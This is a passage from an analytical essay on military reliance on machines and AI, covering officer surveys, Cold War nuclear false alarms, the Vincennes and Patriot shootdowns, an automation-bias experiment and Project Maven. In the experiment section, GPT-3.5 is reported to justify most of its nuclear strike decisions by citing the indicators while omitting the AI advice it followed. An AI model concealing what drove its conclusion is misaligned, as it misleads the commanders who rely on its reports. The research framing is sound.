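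Critics Jon Askonas and Colby Howard also argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that limited experience with drones might have given respondents a skewed picture of them. Respondents had used manned aircraft for about 80 per cent of the strikes they had directed. But Macdonald and Schneider found no significant difference in preference between respondents who had directed armed drones in combat and those who had not. Those with above-average drone experience preferred drones slightly more often, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

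Troops' requests in battle point the other way. A later article in War on the Rocks quotes a unit commander on the endless demand for close air support from Predator and Reaper drones during the fight to retake the Syrian city of Raqqa, when other aircraft were also available. The battle came after the survey, and crews and equipment had improved in between. Heavy demand also doesn't prove that troops liked drones better, since drones can circle for many hours and commanders may request every aircraft they can get. Still, a stated preference for manned aircraft did not keep troops from relying on drones under fire.

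### From stated trust to conduct under pressure

Surveys are probably a good guide to what officers will ask for when they help choose and regulate AI systems. Officers surveyed at the war colleges wanted proof of accuracy, some human control and legal oversight, and they will have time to insist on these before a system enters service.

Officers' answers are a much weaker guide to whether they will follow an aid in a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect crisis decisions. Even in a calm experiment, intentions can differ from behaviour, as they did in Lyons and Stokes's convoy study.

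The surveys also measure different attitudes. Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that an aircraft can complete a mission, from trust, which they define as willingness to use it. Lushenko asked only about trust, which officers could have taken in either sense. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, conclude that trust in AI "is not one thing" and varies between systems, people and contexts.

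The drop of 0.07 for strikes could therefore mean that most officers would give an AI's targeting advice slightly less weight, that a minority would refuse it, or that nobody would act differently. To find out, researchers would have to collect officers' trust ratings and then observe how the same officers respond when an AI contradicts them.

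## How do people treat machine warnings of nuclear attack?

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave several false warnings of nuclear attack, and the people on duty had minutes to decide whether to believe them. These computers followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Even so, declassified memos and official inquiries record what people did when they received such warnings, which surveys of officers can't show.

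*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how American crews escalated a warning. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to work out what a sensor had picked up. If the commander of NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, which had never been used as of October 1980, was a missile attack conference that included the president.

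### A simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, during a software test, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the display matched the pattern of an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled those bombers and missiles.

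Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memo filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, so they began the procedure for a mass raid. Within about a minute, officers at all three command posts noticed that the sensor data did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officials conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

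Brown had an interest in reassuring the president. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", with 1,400 missiles on the screens. But NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very likely false. How quickly NORAD rejected the warning is therefore uncertain, though none of these accounts disputes that the sensors detected nothing.

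People took precautions while they checked. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. According to Brown, nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. So people responded to the alarm with steps that would do little harm if it was false, but not with steps that could start a war. This is consistent with people requiring stronger evidence before taking steps that would do more harm if the alarm was false.

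What people knew about the computer also mattered a good deal. In March 1980, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The second time, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors immediately because a general was monitoring each test, and everyone involved in the second had been given 72 hours' notice. In November 1979, staff had no such reason to expect a simulation on the live display.

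### June 1980

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon later showed submarine-launched missiles.

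Within minutes, all the command posts decided that the warning was wrong. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers rejected it because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The fault lay in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly transmitted messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff had no display of what their equipment was sending, so they could not see the false reports that were alarming the other command posts.

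The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the conference procedure, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The machine's false warning still affected what people did after they had stopped believing it.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Bomber crews started their engines again. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), Strategic Air Command would afterwards no longer send crews to their bombers until NORAD had expressed enough confidence in its system, or the sensors' own data supported the warning.

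That change made Strategic Air Command less responsive to NORAD's computers, but it was reasonable after two false alarms in a week. Starting the engines also carried a risk. When journalists asked after the alarms whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, a Pentagon official could not promise that they wouldn't.

In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former CIA director Robert Gates writes that William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call President Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

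Gates blamed an exercise tape, which would date the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The details fit June better because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily produce the figure 2,200.

If this happened in June and Gates's second-hand account is accurate, Brzezinski believed a warning that officers in the command posts were already rejecting. The officers could see that their screens were erratic and their sensors had detected nothing, while Brzezinski had only a number read out over the phone. Someone with only that information can't tell a real warning from a false one, however sensible their general attitude to machines. Brzezinski still waited for confirmation before calling the president.

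### Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system signalled the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Relations with the West were very tense. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing an exercise on the use of nuclear weapons (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction, not an attack.

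According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also had doubts about the satellites, and the more reliable ground-based radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected the missiles until minutes after launch, so at first their normal readings were little evidence of a false alarm.

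Petrov was also unusually well placed to judge the warning system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most working days fine-tuning its algorithms. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. His distrust therefore came from good evidence about this particular system, and he might have believed the radars if they had shown five missiles.

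Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that the other officers on his team were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders, and suggested that the outcome might have been different with someone else on duty. If so, whether the Soviet warning centre reported an attack depended on who was working that night. That would be a serious case of inconsistent reliance, although the claim rests on Petrov's opinion of colleagues who never faced the same alarm.

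Horowitz probably overstates one officer's influence in writing that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, not to launch as soon as satellites detected missiles. Petrov's centre was responsible for checking satellite warnings before passing them on, and others would have had to decide what to do next. Reporting the warning as real would have made an already tense night more dangerous, but nobody knows by how much.

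### Is the two-sensor rule a form of aversion?

American crews rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely by checking the warnings against the sensors. Hart and Goldwater call the principle "dual phenomenology." Satellites detect a rocket motor's heat, and several minutes later radars track the missile itself. A fire or a reflection that fools an infrared sensor should not also produce a radar track.

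The rule is not a preference for human judgement, though it could be seen as algorithm aversion written into procedure because it requires people to withhold belief from a machine that may be right. Another machine has to confirm the warning, and a duty officer's instinct can't take its place. A human lookout's report of missiles would need confirmation too.

It is also sound reasoning, because working sensors would almost certainly detect a large attack. Suppose that the satellites and the radars would each miss 200 missiles one time in 100, and that their failures are independent. It would then be about 10,000 times more likely for both to detect nothing without an attack than with one. An officer who had put the probability of an attack at 50% should now lower it to about one in 10,000.

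In October 1979, a Pentagon duty officer decided not to escalate an unconfirmed missile warning. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo to Brzezinski, describes a telephone conference at four in the morning on 3 October. One of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The officer considered calling in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as procedure technically required, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

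According to the memo, Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, with four or five minutes left to act. Odom also thought that calling the president would have achieved little, because the data were too uncertain to support a confident decision. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom reported that nobody had found a malfunction or any other definite cause. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the track to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

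Here the check was a second radar, which uses the same physics as the first. A second radar can expose a fault in one of them, but both might mistake the same falling rocket for a missile. Waiting also did little harm because the predicted target was open ocean, and it would be harder to justify if the target were Washington.

Two different sensors are not enough if their data pass through the same faulty equipment. In June 1980, the satellites and radars were all working, but the equipment that passed on NORAD's assessments introduced an error. Strategic Air Command could recognise the error because satellites and one type of radar also sent data there directly. Anyone who saw only NORAD's messages would have had no independent evidence, however many sensors NORAD had.

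The rule also raises the risk of missing a real attack. Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast could destroy command posts and sensors within minutes, so a crew that waits for radar confirmation may lose the time it needs. Crews had recognised false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray or erroneous data.

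Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, argued that the demand for confirmation weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans added an option to launch while under attack. A leader who intends to launch before enemy missiles land has less time to wait for the second sensor. Whether crews can follow the confirmation rule depends partly on decisions that governments make years before an alarm.

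### VRYAN, a warning that nobody could check

In the same years, the Soviet leadership received another kind of machine warning. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a programme called VRYAN, the Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It included a computer model that compared Soviet and American power, on the theory that the United States would be tempted to strike first if the Soviet Union fell too far behind.

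Much of what the West knows about the model comes from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified the review in 2015, as reported in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. It set American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of at least 60, and preferably 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

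The review provides only indirect evidence that leaders trusted this score. The board suspected that they took it seriously because most of them had trained as engineers and might respect a model presented as a scientific measure of the balance of power. This guess about their outlook does not show that the score changed any decision. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) reports that the board also concluded that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. That conclusion concerns Soviet fear of an attack in general, which a leader could have felt without the computer's score.

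Leaders would have found VRYAN's model much harder to test than a satellite warning. They would learn that a missile track was false when no missile landed. But a VRYAN score of 45 was consistent with an attack the next week or no attack for years, so a month without an attack did not prove it wrong. Radar could not confirm or contradict the score either.

VRYAN also relied on people to gather signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that colleagues sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, although they did not think an attack was coming. Unlike Petrov, who reported his doubts along with the alarm, they did not pass theirs on, so leaders in Moscow could easily have taken the reports as independent confirmation of their own fears.

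### An experiment with an AI that recommends a first strike

An undergraduate thesis, summarized in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* (2024 or later), tried to recreate something like Petrov's problem with an AI. Its survey experiment took 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to view 25 warning indicators, estimate the probability that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

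Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Tao had in fact written the assessments to suit the experiment, but described them as based on the same 25 indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI do well each time, while another saw it give an absurdly high estimate once, in a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly quiet, but the AI's assessment gave a 67 per cent probability of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

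| Group | Ordered a strike in the fifth crisis | Number of people that fits the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are reconstructed, but they match all three percentages and add up to 113. The result depends on about 18 people who ordered a strike. The gap between the reliable AI and no AI is 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 41. There was probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

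The people who followed the AI seem to have relied on it heavily. Participants generally ordered a strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61 per cent. Someone with this typical threshold who judged from the indicators that the chance was 20 per cent would have to move almost nine-tenths of the way towards the AI's estimate of 67 per cent before ordering a strike. However, most people who received this advice rejected it, with about two-thirds refusing to strike.

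Tao calls the increase automation bias. That seems fair, because the AI had no data that the participants lacked, and four correct forecasts are little evidence on which to start a nuclear war. But as Tao acknowledges, no group received the same assessment from a human analyst. A confident intelligence officer with four correct forecasts might have persuaded just as many people.

After seeing the AI fail once, participants struck about as rarely as those who had no AI. Tao suggests that simulated failures during training could protect operators against automation bias. This may be right, but the failure in training closely resembled the one in the test, and the experiment had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. Participants may have learned to examine the AI's advice, or they may have just ignored it, as many people did in Dietvorst's experiments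 after seeing a model err.

The sample limits what the experiment implies about leaders. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and none of them risked anything by answering the survey. Tao argues that real decision-makers might rely on an AI less, because they would be more careful, or more, because they would be stressed, short of time and used to years of correct advice. Since all the groups faced the same kind of crisis, the results can't show whether higher stakes would make people rely on an AI more or less.

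Tao also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date. Without AI advice, neither ordered a strike in any of ten runs of the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 ordered a strike in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5 explained five of its nine strikes by describing the indicators themselves as high-risk, without mentioning the advice. A commander reading such an explanation could think that two systems had reached the same conclusion independently, when the second had copied the first. Tao therefore recommends that forces run several AI aids in parallel without feeding one's output to another, a version of the two-sensor rule for software.

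### Playing the president

In The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, Moritz Kütt and colleagues, participants play an American president who learns that sensors have detected hundreds of incoming Russian missiles. Advisers present several options for a nuclear response, and participants have about 15 minutes to choose. In early results reported in 2021, a large majority ordered a nuclear counterstrike.

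These participants did not reject the warning, despite the extremely high stakes. The early results include no comparison with a scenario in which the warning was less certain or came from a different source. The president also hears about the warning from human advisers, who treat it as real and present a short list of responses. Participants could have been deferring to the sensors or the advisers, or doing what they thought was expected of them in the exercise.

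Neither study tested how national leaders or watch officers respond to a machine-learning warning. Tao suggests repeating the thesis experiment with security experts and adding human advice for comparison. In spring 2026, Horowitz judged that the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically did not yet exist.

### How much can the historical record prove?

The famous false alarms are weak evidence that people are good at doubting machines when everything is at stake, because they are a very selective sample. If leaders had believed a false alarm and launched their missiles, the result would have been a nuclear war, so every false alarm on record is one that people survived. Even if one serious false alarm in five would fool everyone who mattered, four in a row would still pass without disaster 41 per cent of the time. The alarms of October and November 1979, June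 1980 and September 1983 are therefore compatible with quite a high risk that any one alarm would lead to war.

Hart and Goldwater's figures provide a little evidence about less famous cases. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American crews held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, and only four threat assessment conferences. One of the four concerned real missiles that Soviet submarines had fired in training in March 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) states that officials contained that alarm at a lower level. False events continued after the repairs, according to later testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

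Crews routinely dismissed warnings, and they were right to, because no attack ever came. But a crew that dismissed every alarm out of habit would have had the same perfect record. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried about this in 1979, writing of "complacency" in the handling of false alerts. Testing whether crews could tell a true alarm from a false one would require exercises that include both.

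The American false alarms also came at calm times. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that they could have gone worse during Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, because officials might have been jumpier. Taking an alarm more seriously then would not necessarily be a mistake, since war would be more likely. But people's doubts about an alarm in calm times are a poor guide to what they would believe in a crisis.

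None of these cases shows how a head of state treats a machine's warning. The people who rejected the alarms were officers whose job was to judge whether the data were valid, and they could phone other command posts or look at the sensors. A president would probably hear a short summary after those officers had failed to rule out an attack. The officers should already have screened out the obviously false alarms, so a president would have more reason to believe the ones that remain. Brzezinski's reaction also suggests that a number alone can be persuasive.

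Machine learning could remove some of the clues that the officers used. The June 1980 fault corrupted messages at random, so the numbers kept changing and contradicted each other. A model trained on simulated attacks might instead make a mistake that looks like an attack, and send the same convincing picture to every command post, much as the test software did in November 1979. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people normally can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they can't be sure the conclusion is correct.

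In November 1979, separate satellite and radar data showed that a convincing warning of attack was false. An early-warning aid that combined both into a single probability might be more accurate on average. But if its users could no longer see the separate readings, they would have to trust the result or reject it on instinct.

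## What do air-defence accidents show about inconsistent reliance?

Officers rejected false alarms of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980 largely by checking the sensors. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes also had accurate sensor data on 3 July 1988, but they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles received false classifications, and their missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. The official inquiries only partly support the view that the Vincennes crew ignored a machine that was right while the Patriot crews obeyed one that was wrong.

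The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Two missiles hit the plane about seven minutes later. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of a possible threat to deciding to fire. During that time, one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

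The crew made two mistakes, the first about the aircraft's identity. Military and civil aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was sending only the type of code civil aircraft use. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the query equipment stayed pointed at the airfield until someone adjusted its range by hand. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there.

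The other error was in the reported altitude. The ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, a petty officer reported that it was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without confirming it on the console in front of him, and later told investigators he had no reason to doubt his people.

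### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The Navy's investigation does not support CSET's statement that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Nor does it support the claim by Kahn and colleagues, who cite CSET's study, that the crew rejected a correct identification. In his review of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was. An operator gave the aircraft its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy".

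Aegis had correct data on the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, and a person might have inferred from it that the aircraft was harmless. The code was weak evidence, because any aircraft can send a civil code and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did. The steady climb was better evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crowe was less sure, because he thought the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 report, and he doubted that the altitude report was decisive.

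It is also unclear whether anyone rejected the data. The petty officer may have misread the display, or called out the falling range and let others take it for altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort conflicting information to fit that expectation. Memory errors also confused the accounts. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time, and investigators could not recover what he and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

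The senior officers trusted what people told them about the machine's data without checking it against the machine, so this was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen indicated that it was coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the transponder query, probably because a power supply had failed without alerting its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

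The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria were much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

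The crew also had little to check the warning against. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. It also lacked one set of the codes coalition aircraft were using. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of them involving Patriot.

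On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system engaged anything. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, this time without anyone accepting a recommendation to fire. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected position and locked on to the F/A-18.

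That officer believed the warning enough to prepare for an attack, but had not decided to shoot. The fatal mistake was about the machine's settings, and more scepticism about its classifications might not have prevented it.

### Why did one crew contradict the data and another follow it?

The crews' expectations explain why they erred in different directions better than danger or haste does, since all of them thought they might be under attack and had very little time. The Vincennes had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before. The Patriot crews were expecting missiles. In each case the crew settled on the more threatening interpretation. Because Aegis data contradicted that interpretation and Patriot's classification supported it, the same readiness to see an attack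 looks like distrust of the machine on the Vincennes and excessive trust in Kuwait. Petrov's case fits too, since the warning he rejected did not match the attack he expected.

The form of the output probably also mattered. Patriot presented a conclusion that a crew could act on directly, while Aegis presented numbers that sailors had to read, interpret and call out over a crowded voice circuit. Correct data could be lost at each of those steps.

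*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the causes to much earlier software decisions by procurement officials and contractors. It attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the programs. The inquiries partly support this. They describe classification criteria that fit a friendly aircraft and query equipment that did not follow the aircraft an operator had selected, and both are design faults. But design alone can't explain why an experienced officer on the Vincennes did not look at his own console.

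### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offered much the same settings in CSET's comparison. At one end, people identify every aircraft themselves. At the other, the system fires unless someone stops it. The two services chose differently:

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement by default, under guidance from 2002 | Several sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft |
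| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the transponder equipment may fail |
| Main responsibility | Largely left to the system | Placed on the sailors on watch |

This comparison explains the shooting down of the Tornado better than that of the airliner. CSET's evidence about Navy training comes from a 1991 manual, published three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had learned to use Aegis. Scepticism about the machine also did not mean restraint, because the manual requires sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get a correct transponder reply.

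The Army's default would have suited a war with many more enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But because real missiles were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. With 900 real missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise argues that automation would have made more sense under heavy missile attack.

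### Patriot before and after the accidents

The Army's reliance on Patriot had already changed once before 2003. When the system entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this was dangerous, but the Army carried on.

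Two accidents in less than two weeks reversed the policy. The Tornado accident led to the standby order. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each engagement, but a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Hawley judged that this decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

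The Army also began to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, though it did not lengthen training much. It is harder to tell whether the crews' own trust fell, because even a crew that still believed every symbol on the screen no longer had institutional permission to act on it.

Later crews could learn little from punishment about which error to fear. The head of US Central Command sent the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes a letter of censure for not checking what he told the captain, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. After US missiles downed a Navy jet, an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", for not stopping the engagement after launch. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

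### What inconsistent reliance costs a commander

People looking at the same aircraft in 1988 reached different conclusions. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, while others were sure it was an F-14. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two crew members thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and he thought F-14s were poor at attacking ships. So some of the difference between the two captains was reasonable. Other differences have less to do with the situation, such as those linked to AI background in the nine-country aircraft experiment.

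Practice also differed between units. In 2003, Patriot and Aegis were part of the same combined air defence, but the Defense Science Board found that they could not reliably share or match their data. How a returning pilot with a broken transponder was treated could therefore depend on which service was tracking the aircraft.

How a crew behaves in calm conditions may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a crisis. In the month before the airliner was shot down, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. The Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness rating, and its crew had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic but had never been in combat. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 hours after its strike group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. TWZ's *How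 USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis had hit back with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also lists rushed training and failed equipment as causes, so this crew may have lacked good data rather than ignored it.

Because of such variation, a machine's own test results poorly predict how the machine and its crew will perform together. Investigators found that Aegis had worked exceptionally well on the day the Vincennes destroyed an airliner. Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles pass a battery, and that its computer labels all ten missiles correctly but also mislabels ten of the aircraft as missiles. The computer is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A crew that follows every label stops all the missiles but shoots down ten friendly aircraft. A crew that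 checks the labels might catch nine of the ten false ones but doubt three of the true ones, and so shoot down one friendly aircraft and let three missiles through.

A commander could plan for a crew that follows every label by keeping friendly aircraft out of range, or for a crew that hesitates by having a second battery cover the same area. A commander who doesn't know which kind of crew is on duty has to take both precautions or accept a risk of unknown size.

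### The cases that nobody investigated

These accidents are on record because they ended badly, so they can't show how common either error is. If a crew misreads an altitude but the airliner isn't shot down, nobody analyses the ship's tapes. Successful reliance also gets little attention. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were predicted to land, and no board of inquiry examined how those crews had used their computers.

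The Patriot shootdowns amounted to two losses in 41,000 flights, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. That rate is for the whole system of machine, crew and transponder. To measure how readily crews accepted false classifications, we would also need to know how many false classifications there were. There were certainly more than two. An eyewitness account in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The system corrected some of these errors itself, and once a contractor's technician burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. If there were four false tracks in the war, half of them ended in a launch, but if there were 200, only one in a hundred did.

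The accidents are better evidence against a general rule that mortal danger reliably makes military crews reject machine outputs. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute to judge a symbol and no good way to check it. The crew fired, as its training and the rules of engagement allowed.

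## Has reluctance slowed the military adoption of AI?

Nine years passed between the start of America's main AI targeting project and the order to make its chief product a permanent programme. Soldiers' distrust explains little of that delay, which was due more to budgets, contracts and disconnected data. The number of people using the system grew quickly after the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. Nuclear forces have been much more cautious about AI, especially in launch decisions, and the high stakes probably contribute to that caution.

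### How Maven spread

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up the team behind Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System is the project's software platform for intelligence and targeting, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources of data.

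A strike with the system goes roughly like this:

1. Computer-vision models search drone video and satellite images, and put a yellow box around possible targets.
2. A user selects a target and checks the label.
3. The software ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval.
5. After the strike, analysts use new images to assess the damage.

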